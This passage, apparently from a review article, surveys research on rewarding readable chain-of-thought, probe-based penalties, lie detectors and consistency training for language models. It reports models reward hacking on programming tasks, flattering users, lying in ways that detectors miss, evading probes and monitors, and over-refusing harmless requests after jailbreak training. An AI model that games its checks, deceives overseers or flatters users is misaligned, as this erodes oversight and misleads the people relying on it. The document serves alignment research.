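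Anwar and colleagues call these two routes replacement and revelation. In replacement, the model changes both its reasoning and its behavior. In revelation, it keeps the behavior and makes the strategy readable. The reward favors neither, so which one occurs depends on what the model could already do and how easily training finds it. The support model had disclosed defects in 99 percent of cases before it was taught to conceal them, so training could easily bring that honesty back. A model that had never been honest about defects might keep denying them and learn only to state that strategy more clearly. The fall in denials is welcome, but it is weak evidence that an information reward makes models more honest.

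The researchers also trained an undamaged 7-billion-parameter model on three collections of harmful requests and tested how well a linear probe and two CoT monitors could predict, partway through the reasoning, whether the reply would be safe. The probe used the activations at the most recent word fragment. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe replies) rose from 71 to 80 percent on one collection, from 74 to 77 on another and from 69 to 74 on the last. The monitors improved by 3 to 11 points. The researchers hadn't trained the model against the probe or the monitors, so these gains can't come from the model learning to satisfy them. The probe predicted only whether a reply would be harmful, so the result doesn't show that probes for lying would also improve.

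The researchers also tested whether the reasoning affects the answer or merely accompanies it. They looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points. In the compressed model, the share of chains with at least one such passage rose from 37 to 42 percent, matching the original model, but the margins of error overlap widely.

### Paying for admissions

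In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a model for saying when something in the prompt has influenced its answer. They built 3,810 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair are identical except for an influence added to one of them, which may be relevant evidence, a suggested answer, a request to underperform or a motive to deceive. The answer that an influence pushes toward is called its target.

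They tried three kinds of training, including reinforcement learning. A judge model checked whether the final answer hit the target. In a separate call, it read only the reasoning and decided whether the model being trained openly relied on the influence and committed to the target. The reward was based on both verdicts.

| | Reasoning shows reliance | Reasoning shows no reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer hits the target | +4 | −2 |
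| Answer misses the target | −2 | 0 |

Under the table, a model scores 4 if it gives in to an influence and admits it, but 0 if it considers the influence, rejects it and answers honestly, because the judge's instructions explicitly count a rejection as showing no reliance. In 1,890 of the 3,810 pairs, about half, the target is a wrong or deceptive answer. The shop assistant would score 4 if it told the shopkeeper that her product works and wrote that her savings were the reason, but 0 if it decided that her savings don't change the evidence.

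Yielding has a higher expected reward than resisting even when the judge often misses the admission. If the judge recognizes it with probability *p*, yielding earns 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, on average, which exceeds the 0 for resisting when *p* is above one third.

The table also penalizes some truthful reports. In the 1,284 pairs with a suggested answer, the suggestion is always correct. If a model works out the sum itself, gets the same number and truthfully reports that it didn't need the suggestion, it loses 2 for hitting the target without showing reliance. It would have earned 4 by crediting the suggestion. The reward can therefore teach a model to claim that a suggestion influenced its answer when it didn't.

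Fu and colleagues say such a reply scores zero because it gives no evidence of reliance and the two verdicts agree. They also acknowledge that the reward doesn't guarantee accuracy on the tasks. A table that rewarded a clearly stated rejection equally would remove the incentive to yield. Their other two methods don't have this problem. In both, a copy of the original model receives private guidance to explain what role the influence played, including when it played none, and the trained model learns to imitate that copy.

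In one of the paper's examples, training made the model's reasoning more readable but its answer no more honest. The model plays a product manager under pressure to increase downloads of a privacy app that secretly collects user data. Before training, it rejected deception in its reasoning but advertised the app's privacy anyway. After each kind of training, it wrote in its reasoning that the pressure for downloads decided the matter, and it still advertised privacy. Monitors that had almost always missed the link between the pressure and the answer now always found it. Reward description training likewise made the model's conduct easier to explain without improving it.

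### Whether these rewards escape Goodhart's law

An information reward is itself a measure that has become a target, and it comes apart from its purpose in several ways.

Reasoning can predict an output without stating the motive. "I will tell her it works" predicts the assistant's reply perfectly but doesn't mention her savings. The reasoning of Yan and Hewitt's models, which led to long answers without mentioning length, could also score well on mutual information. The mathematics doesn't cover motives because it applies only to properties of the output. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis extends to properties of the model itself or of how it computes, and value integration is such a property. An information reward could help a monitor foresee a false claim without showing why the model made it.

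The reward also doesn't measure whether anyone else can read the reasoning, because it uses the model's own probabilities. The researchers tested this with simple equations, rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for correct answers that a monitor expected to be wrong. Across five runs that included the information reward, the model stopped misleading the monitor in one and misled it part of the time in three. In the fifth, which had by far the highest information score, the model's reasoning was largely unreadable to outsiders and it failed at the equations. The researchers suggest calculating the probabilities with another model, which couldn't follow a private code, but haven't tested this. The limit in the later paper serves the same purpose less directly.

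Optimizing too hard also causes ordinary failures. When the cap on the information reward was too high, the same small model wrote very simple reasoning and degenerate programs that often failed even as hacks. When the cap was too low, it kept cheating. A DeepSeek model needed a different scale because its raw scores were almost a hundred times smaller. A developer who can measure the true hacking rate can tune these settings, but no such rate exists for value integration.

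The simplest way to game this reward would be to state the output in the reasoning. In Lean, 53 percent of the chains contained the complete output, compared with none under an accurate grader. When the researchers deleted the copied text, monitor accuracy hardly changed, and they concluded that the model was mostly using its reasoning to write drafts. They also trained gpt-oss-120b with prompts that told it about the reward. With one of these prompts, the share of chains that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4 to 55 percent, and the information score was 26 percent higher than with the ordinary prompt. Anwar and colleagues consider the difference unimportant because a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1 percent of cases. The rise in repetition is still a warning, since it took only 500 training steps and a description of the grader.

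### Other monitors, other tasks and larger models

A model that earns reward from one monitor may learn to write what that monitor recognizes. The information reward avoids this because it uses no monitor. Fu and colleagues did use one, so they evaluated their models with three others: Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-120b. The monitor used in training was also a Qwen model, but the gains also appeared with the other two. On a scale of 0 to 100, the smallest model's score rose after reinforcement learning by 2.8 points with the Qwen monitor, 5.0 with Llama and 7.9 with gpt-oss-120b.

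The score is a variant of g-mean², and the paper shows that its detection rate can overstate a monitor's performance. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 85 times out of 100 with a hint and 25 times without it, and the monitor flags 68 of the 85. The hint caused at least 60 of those answers. If all 60 were flagged, the monitor caught all of them. But 25 of the flags may have fallen on answers the model would have given anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 43 of the 60, or 72 percent. Fu and colleagues therefore report both an optimistic and a pessimistic score. Across three models, three kinds of training and three monitors, the optimistic score rose in all 27 combinations and the pessimistic one in 26. The increases ranged from almost nothing to 30 points.

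Transfer to other tasks is less certain. The test questions were new but came from the same twelve categories used in training, so the study shows transfer only to new questions, not to new kinds of influence. Results also varied by category. When a 9-billion-parameter model learned from written examples, its optimistic score with the Qwen monitor rose from 32 to 80 on deception but fell from 40 to 19 on factual questions with added evidence. The researchers didn't test their models under instructions to conceal their reasoning or evade a monitor.

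No one has published an experiment using these rewards on a leading commercial model. The largest model trained in the three papers is gpt-oss-120b, and the information rewards ran for at most 2,000 training steps. Anwar and colleagues tested their method on reasoning they had damaged on purpose. They don't know whether it would repair reasoning that had become uninformative during ordinary training, or whether the gains would survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor. On science questions, they found no meaningful change in gpt-oss-120b's ability to control what its reasoning reveals, after accounting for length. A more capable model might learn that control more easily, and might also succeed at using the private codes that ruined the small model's arithmetic.

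## Using internal probes as a training signal

A developer can also build the reward from a probe's score, subtracting it if the probe detects something bad and adding it if it detects something good. Because probes read activations, they might pick up things that never appear in the text. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives two examples: whether a model did something for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Both are close to the definition of value integration. The experiments so far have had narrower targets (hallucination, lying about facts in the prompt, reward hacking and flattery), and none trained a model on a probe for its values. The training worked in several of these experiments, though many safety researchers would keep probes out of training.

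### How the score reaches the model

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy-gradient methods. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and R(y) the reward for that reply. The average reward is the sum of π(y | x) × R(y) over all possible replies. Its gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average fastest. Since ∇π = π × ∇ ln π, the gradient is

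∇(average reward) = average of R(y) × ∇ ln π(y | x).

The algorithm estimates the right-hand side from a sample of replies and their rewards. The reward is only a multiplier that sets how strongly each update changes the probability of a particular reply.

This derivation treats R(y) as a fixed number for each reply. That is correct for a customer's rating, but a probe's score comes from activations, which depend on the parameters too. If the reward is the task reward minus λ times a probe score s, the exact gradient has a second term:

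−λ × average of ∇s.

This term measures how the same text's score would change if the parameters changed. Standard algorithms leave it out. They record the probe's score, such as 0.93, without computing how it depends on the parameters. Taufeeque and colleagues make this argument in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) and conclude that no gradient flows through the probe, so training never directly teaches a model to write the same reply with different activations.

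A developer could put the term back by adding the probe's score to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and differentiating through it. For a linear probe, each training step would then push the activations in the direction opposite to the probe's weights. The shop assistant could keep telling the shopkeeper, in the same words, that her product works while its deception score fell. Lowering the probe's weighted sum by 5 takes the score from 0.93 to 0.08. A linear probe reads only one direction among thousands, so the model could keep the same information in the others.

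### Why indirect pressure can still favor evasion

Leaving the second term out removes one way for the model to lower the score without improving its behavior. Another way remains, because the reward still favors any text that happens to get a low score. Suppose the shop assistant samples three replies, and the reward is the customer's rating minus λ times the probe's score. The figures are invented.

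| Reply | Rating | Probe score | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Flattering, usual wording | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1.70 |
| Flattering, unusual wording | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With λ at 1, the average reward is 0.38. Training makes the unusual flattery more likely, the usual flattery less likely and the honest reply slightly less likely. This can happen without any change in how the model represents flattery, because this probe mostly misses the unusual kind.

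With λ above 2.4, the honest reply earns the most. A strong penalty works here because even the unusual flattery has a higher probe score than honesty. If the model came across a flattering reply that also scored 0.05, no value of λ would help, and the developer would have to rely on the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each reply a probability proportional to

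reference probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose the reference model writes the undetectable flattery once for every 10,000 honest replies, and the flattery earns 0.6 more reward. With the KL penalty weight β at 0.1, the trained model would write about 4 flattering replies for every 100 honest ones. With β at 0.05, it would write about 16 for every honest one. Halving this weight can therefore turn a mostly honest model into a mostly flattering one.

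Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar dependence in programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Models evaded the probe when the KL and probe penalties were weak, but when both were strong enough, training produced honest models that solved the tasks as well as models with no incentive to cheat.

### Representation drift

Training can also make a probe inaccurate through representation drift, a change in how the model internally encodes a concept, even when nobody is training against the probe. The developer fits the probe's weights to the activations of one version of the model, and further training changes those activations.

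In a simplified example, each activation consists of two numbers. Cheating replies sit near (3, 0) and honest ones near (−3, 0), and a probe uses the first number to tell them apart. If training moves the two groups to (0, 3) and (0, −3), the old probe gives both the same score, but a new probe that uses the second number separates them perfectly.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained models, without any probe penalty, on a task that rewarded hardcoding the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe fitted to examples from the task still detected the cheating perfectly.

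The models may have changed their view of the cheating as well as how they encoded it. The share of responses that endorsed it as acceptable rose from 10–40 percent to 45–65 percent. If a model no longer treats something as dishonest, a probe for dishonesty has less to detect. A new probe fitted to examples of cheating can detect cheating, but it can't show whether the model still represents cheating as wrong, which matters more for measuring value integration.

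In these experiments, adding a probe penalty caused no more drift than ordinary training did. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by the research organization FAR.AI, gives two reasons to expect this. Models depend on their internal representations, so suppressing those representations tends to reduce capability, and typical training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. FAR.AI therefore thinks evading a probe is harder than evading a monitor that reads only text.

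Later evidence is less favorable. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a flaw in the grading, and penalized replies that a probe flagged. The model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. Drift appeared after cheating had become the dominant behavior. The probe then scored the same text an average of 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when applied to the trained model's activations instead of the original model's.

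When the researchers discarded flagged replies instead of penalizing them, some models still cheated but their representations didn't drift. That suggests cheating alone was not enough to cause the drift and the penalty contributed to it. The policy-gradient argument doesn't rule out this effect of the penalty, because the parameters that produce the words also produce the activations. Reinforcing replies with low scores may therefore strengthen whatever internal processing gave them those scores.

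### Rewarding corrections of made-up claims

The most elaborate success so far concerns hallucination. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to correct its own mistakes, using questions from a collection of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for fitting the probes. The system works in three steps:

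1. One probe finds the claims in an answer that someone could check, and another estimates the probability that the model made each one up.
2. When that probability is high, the model looks at the claim again in a separate context. It decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short response to match.
3. A probe for retractions or a probe for corrections grades the response. The original model also judges whether the response is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of these scores.

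During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text from the model being trained. The copy never changes, so the score depends only on the text. The missing gradient term is therefore exactly zero, and drift in the model being trained can affect the reward only through its text. A text can still produce misleading activations in the frozen copy, the same weakness that any reward model has. The readability and relevance scores are partly meant to make such texts less likely.

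After 360 training steps, the model hallucinated 58 percent less than the original model when it ran with the probes and chose the best of 32 candidate responses to each suspicious claim. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model already hallucinated roughly 30 percent less with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so much of the reduction comes from running the probes alongside the model and doesn't require reinforcement learning.

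Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the model was scoring well through shortcuts. A model could hallucinate less by making fewer claims, but the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a 2-point drop on one test of general knowledge. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, which suggests little drift, though the researchers checked this in only one training run.

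The monitoring probes still caught only 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model handled 42 percent of those badly. Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the results, so a systematic error in its fact-checking could affect both, though the researchers audited its labels by hand. The main practical advantage was cost. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

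Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier for the model than evading the probes, but acknowledge that this could change with more optimization. Their design is also better suited to checking facts than detecting motives. Probes on a frozen copy can detect whether the original model represents a claim as false. But if the new model has acquired a motive that the original lacked, the copy's activations may not show it. Reading the new model's own activations might reveal the motive, but the reward could then drift as the model trains.

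### When lie detectors led to honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe more indirectly, to help label the training data. They built 65,000 conversations in which the prompt contains facts that a model might conceal. In one, a company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. Each conversation comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one, defined as an answer that contradicts the prompt.

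The researchers fitted a linear probe to 5 percent of the conversations. They then simulated inexpensive raters who prefer lies unless the probe flags an answer, in which case a more careful rater checks it. They assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie, and these values determined how often the raters chose each answer. The raters chose an undetected lie over the truth 73 percent of the time. The paper's formula gives 12 percent for a detected lie, although its text says about 5 percent.

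Cundy and Gleave trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these choices in two ways. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the fixed pairs of answers. The other was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method in which the model writes its own answers, and a reward model fitted to the raters' choices scores them. Three conditions favored honesty:

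- The detector caught most lies. When it caught fewer than about 70 percent, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85 percent of their answers. In one run with a detector that caught 95 percent, the model lied in 8 percent.
- The KL penalty was strong. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, lying fell toward zero as β increased. With β below 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies, and the wording became increasingly formulaic. With a detector that caught about 90 percent, β mattered much less.
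- The model explored less. Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25 percent of their answers at realistic detection rates. DPO never tests the model's own answers against the reward, so the model has little chance to learn which lies go undetected.

If the detector caught each lie with probability p regardless of its content, the average reward for a lie would be 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. This exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if p is below one third. Yet models lied most of the time even when the detector caught well over half of the lies in the data. The detector's mistakes evidently followed a pattern, and training pushed the models toward the kinds of lie the detector tended to miss.

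A more accurate reward model made this worse, because it was better at predicting which lies would escape detection. The favorable results may therefore not hold for larger systems. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples of undetected lies to learn the pattern, although lie detectors also tend to be more accurate on larger models. They also note that developers of reasoning models are using lower and lower KL penalties. The Llama model had been trained to be honest before the experiment, and they used only one dataset, with at least two training runs per setting.

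The detector was still somewhat useful after training. In one run that produced a mostly deceptive model, the lies scored just low enough to avoid being flagged, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90 percent of lies, a training method with little exploration, and a strong KL penalty toward an honest reference model. They also recommend monitoring with a measure that was not used for labeling.

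### Penalizing cheating on programming problems

*Steering RL Training*, a 2025 post on a project that Nanda and Engels advised, reported an unusually good result from an early experiment on reward hacking. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. The original model did this, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of cases. Without a countermeasure, the model discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every training run, and the resulting models cheated on 79 percent of test problems.

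The researchers fitted a linear probe to the original model's activations on cheating and honest solutions to similar problems. Whenever the probe flagged a reply, they subtracted a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution. The probe classified only about 80 percent of replies correctly during training, but the model didn't learn to cheat in any of the three runs. For comparison, the researchers simulated a monitor with 90 percent accuracy by randomly flipping one in ten of the correct labels. With that monitor, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the models cheated 15 percent of the time on average.

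The post suggests that the probe may have detected early signs of cheating as well as cheating itself, but does not test this. There were also possible signs of evasion. Across all the monitors, accuracy fell by about 16 points during the minority of runs in which the model learned to cheat, and changed little in the others. One of the three runs that used the probe to discard replies, instead of penalizing them, ended in cheating. The post also mentions a run that cheated despite a probe penalty, which is hard to reconcile with its main result. With three runs per setting, these patterns are only suggestive.

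Wong and colleagues followed up with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps, and the simple probe penalty mostly failed. The models learned to cheat in most runs and ended up solving slightly fewer problems than before training. Simulated monitors with random errors now did at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate. As in the lie-detector study, a model can learn to exploit a monitor's errors only if they follow a pattern.

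The probes' training data probably explains much of the disagreement. The probe in the earlier post was trained on examples of cheating on this kind of problem, while the standard probe in the follow-up was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs and then repeated those runs with the same order of training data, the model did not learn to cheat in any of them and there was no drift. In seven runs with a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating effectively, but drift lowered its scores by 0.32. A model's behavior can therefore improve while the probe loses accuracy, so good behavior at the end of training does not prove that the probe still works.

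Across settings, cheating became rarer as the penalty made up more of the reward, but drift tended to increase. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40 percent of runs broke down, producing only incorrect answers while drifting away from the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues, however, found that strong penalties could produce honest models without loss of ability, so the safe range probably depends on the task and the probe.

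### Frozen and retrained probes

A developer whose probe has become inaccurate might fit a new one to the model's current activations and continue. Nanda worries more about this than about training against a frozen probe, meaning one whose weights stay the same throughout. (A frozen probe can still read the activations of a changing model, as in the programming experiments. Prasad and colleagues froze the copy of the model as well.)

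A model can lower a frozen probe's score by moving the information to a different direction in its activations, where a new probe fitted after training can probably still find it. If the developer refits the probe every 100 steps, the probe keeps detecting the information as it moves. The score can then stay low only if the behavior stops or if the information takes a form that no probe of that kind can detect. Training against a refitted probe is therefore more likely to change the behavior than training against a frozen one, but a failure would do more damage because later probes might fail too.

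A reader of Nanda's post objected that if a model's first shift left the information readable by a new linear probe, its next shift probably would too. Nanda replied that repeatedly refitting the probe puts much more pressure on whether probes can read the information at all. He presents this as an intuition for researchers to test, and says he doesn't know whether a new probe would work even after training against a frozen one. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodically retraining the probe made little difference to how often training produced an honest model, which is some evidence against the expected benefit.

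Another reader suspected that policy-gradient training would damage a wider range of probes than differentiating through a single probe, because a model without exact information about that probe might learn a more general way to avoid detection. No experiment here tests this for probes, but Wong and colleagues found something similar for language models that judged the replies. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 points, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 points. A developer who trains on one probe and tests with another should check how much the two probes' errors overlap.

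### Whether training can find an honest policy

The mixed results may depend largely on how easily training can find an honest policy that also earns a high reward. Nanda points out that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters) tends to find the solution that is easiest to reach. If the model can do well on a task honestly, the probe only has to make evasion harder to learn than honesty, but if the model can do well only by defeating the probe, the probe has to withstand the full optimization pressure of training.

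Prasad and colleagues gave their model an easy, honest way to earn a high reward. It could correct a claim when it knew the truth and retract it when it didn't. Wong and colleagues also used a probe against hallucination, but their model wrote short biographies and earned more reward for including more facts, so inventing facts was an easy way to earn more. The simple probe penalty had no effect, and an improved version reduced hallucination by only 9 points. The probe caught 68 percent of the hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30 percent of those that appeared as the model learned to exploit the reward. The two studies also differed in the model, the probes and the source of the activations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

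Wong and colleagues tested this more directly in the programming task by changing the difficulty of the problems. The original model could solve about 20 percent of the hard set and 49 percent of the easy set. Without any monitor, all runs on the hard set learned to cheat. On the easy set, 60 percent did, and they began about 70 steps later. Easier problems also made cheating less common in runs with probe penalties. The model earned reward from correct solutions more often on these problems, so it had less to gain from the loophole.

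Their third task is closest to the shopkeeper's case. Patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A simple probe penalty didn't reduce flattery. The researchers then replaced some of the hard questions with easier ones, made the probe more sensitive and discarded flagged replies instead of penalizing them. Flattery fell by 22.4 points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and performance fell by only 1.2 points.

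In that task, honesty earned more reward than flattery whenever the model knew the answer. The shop assistant has the opposite incentive, because its customers rate flattery above the truth, and a probe penalty would have to outweigh that difference in ratings on every reply.

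## Training models to pass consistency tests

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a loaded prompt the same way it responds to the plain one. It needs no labels for deception, because the model's own answer to the plain prompt is the target. The shop assistant already tells the truth when someone simply asks whether the supplement works, so a developer could use that answer to train it for the conversation with the shopkeeper. Experiments so far have covered factual questions, harmful requests and faults that researchers planted, but none has trained a model on its values in general.

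### How the training works

The method that later work builds on comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model a plain question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's own guess.
3. Train the model to produce the recorded response when it sees the altered prompt.

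The third step is ordinary fine-tuning, which minimizes

loss = −ln P(recorded response | altered prompt).

If the assistant gives its truthful reply with probability 0.2 when the shopkeeper mentions her savings, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11. The formula doesn't depend on whether the recorded response is true.

Chua and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 10,000 prompts and responses. In the altered prompts, the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, so that the model would learn to ignore the suggestion rather than reject it. For most influences, the researchers measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. They trained a control model on its own answers to plain prompts.

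The table gives this measure in percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Influence | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
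| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight influences not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the influence used in training fell by 86 percent, and the effects of the other eight fell by 37 percent on average, compared with 12 percent for the control. The training also made persuasive rationalizations less common. On one set of exam questions, the share of responses with coherent reasoning toward the biased answer fell from 27 to 15 percent.

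The training didn't carry over evenly to other influences, however. It barely reduced the effect of the order in which two options appeared, perhaps because that prompt contains no extra text the model could learn to ignore. The model's answers also didn't become more consistent when the researchers reworded a question, which is one of the things Moore and colleagues' consistency test measures. And when the training used a single wording of the user's suggestion instead of dozens, it reduced the effect of untrained influences by only 20 percent on average. The model had learned to ignore certain kinds of remark, which is a narrower skill than holding a position.

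The model may also have learned to ignore things it shouldn't. On tasks that require it to repeat a user's mistakes, its accuracy fell from 52 to 45 percent.

### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried the method on newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They trained four open Gemma models and the commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sycophancy is a tendency to side with the user, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfill a request it would normally refuse. They compared Chua's method, which works on the model's output, with a new one that works on its activations. The new method minimizes the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts, over the text that both share at the end.

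The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are in percent.

| Measure | Before | Output method | Activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Accuracy on the same exam questions without a suggestion | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, first test | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, second test | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered, first test | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |
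| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered, second test | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |

Gemini had little sycophancy to remove. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had more, and the output method increased how often it avoided the user's wrong answer from 68 to 80 percent. The drop in successful jailbreaks was much larger, but the model also refused harmless requests much more often. Every target response in the jailbreak training was a refusal, so refusing more often was an easy way to reduce the loss. The two tests of harmless requests had only 105 and 86 prompts. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

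They also looked at whether the two methods change a model's internal processing in the same way. In a small Gemma model, training on outputs made the answers to plain and loaded prompts more alike but moved the activations for the two prompts further apart. Distance between activations is a crude measure, and some of it may have nothing to do with the answer. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to answer two prompts alike without processing them more alike.

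Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples where the model refused the plain harmful request. They warn that without this filter, the same procedure could make a model consistently unsafe.

### Consistency over the wrong values

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute tested what happens when the model's plain answers are already bad. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

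The two methods described above reduced reward hacking by 49 to 55 percentage points. They also reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice starts to misbehave more broadly, by about 17 points. Sycophancy rose by 19 points under the activation method and 10 under the output method, though the second increase could be due to chance. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Their responses to plain prompts often had the same fault, so the training target contained it.

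Africa and Mani think the results differ because one fault is more stable than the other. The sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. Training that favors agreement would then preserve sycophancy and remove reward hacking. Their evidence is partial, because a control that trained models on their own replies, without selecting for consistency, also reduced reward hacking by 7 points. Some of the benefit therefore comes from retraining on self-written text. The same control left sycophancy almost unchanged.

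Commercial assistants may be less exposed to this risk. Among the Llama models, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base versions but hardly changed in those already trained as assistants. The experiments also used planted faults, and none involved scheming. Still, the shop assistant's developer should check its plain answers first. If training on customer ratings has led it to say yes even when someone simply asks, consistency training could spread that answer to every other setting.

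Training a model to be consistent in one respect can also make it worse in another. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its work. Its frustration score fell from 4.5 to 0.5 on a 10-point scale, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49 to 87 percent. The model had apparently learned to keep engaging under pressure, even with dangerous requests it should have refused.

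Training against one problem sometimes helped with another. Training the same model on jailbreaks reduced its sycophancy by 58 percent, but didn't lower the jailbreak success rate, which was 51 percent. These comparisons come from a single model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to others.

### Refusals and fixed answers

A consistency score can also be high because a model says very little. Suppose a developer writes ten pairs of prompts about a shop's products. The first prompt in each pair asks a plain question, and the second comes from someone with a stake in the answer. A pair earns one point if both replies take the same position or both refuse to answer.

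Suppose a consistency test has ten pairs of prompts about health products and awards a point for each pair that gets matching answers. An assistant that replies to all twenty prompts that it can't comment on health products scores 10 out of 10, as would one that always answers "Yes, it works". Another assistant reasons about each case and gives the same correct answer to both prompts in eight pairs. In the ninth, the second customer mentions that she is pregnant, and the assistant rightly changes its advice. In the tenth, it gives in to a seller and praises a useless product. It scores 8, although only one of the two lost points reflects dishonesty. A developer who picked the higher score would release the first assistant, which never showed whether it was honest.

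VAL-Bench, the test of paired opposing prompts, has this weakness. Gupta and colleagues' judge model gave sample pairs of refusals a score of 92 and pairs written to agree fully a score of 82. A model trained on this judge's scores would therefore gain more by refusing everything than by answering with perfect consistency.

Refusals explain less of the published ranking than one might expect. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score, 69, and refused both prompts in 15 percent of pairs. But it refused only one prompt in another 30 percent. The benchmark scores those pairs as neutral, which pulls the average toward 50. The published figures imply a score of about 71 if every pair with a refusal is left out.

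Claude Sonnet 4 refused much less, but in 15 percent of pairs it answered both prompts by saying that it lacked information. Even if all those pairs received the top rating, removing them along with the refusals would still leave its score at about 63, far above GPT-4o's 25. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but most of this gap must have another cause. The loophole would matter more if a developer trained on the score.

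### Rewarding agreement itself

The clearest cases of a consistency score failing to serve its purpose involve a simpler kind of agreement. A model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns reward if it matches the majority, on the assumption that the most common answer is usually right.

Suppose a model answers A 40 percent of the time, B 35 percent and C 25 percent, and B is correct. If training rewards the most common answer in a set of samples, it will usually reward A. This makes A more likely, and so the most common answer even more often. Eventually the model always answers A, which makes it perfectly consistent but reduces its accuracy from 35 percent to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) formalizes this argument, in which the model converges on whichever answer it already favored.

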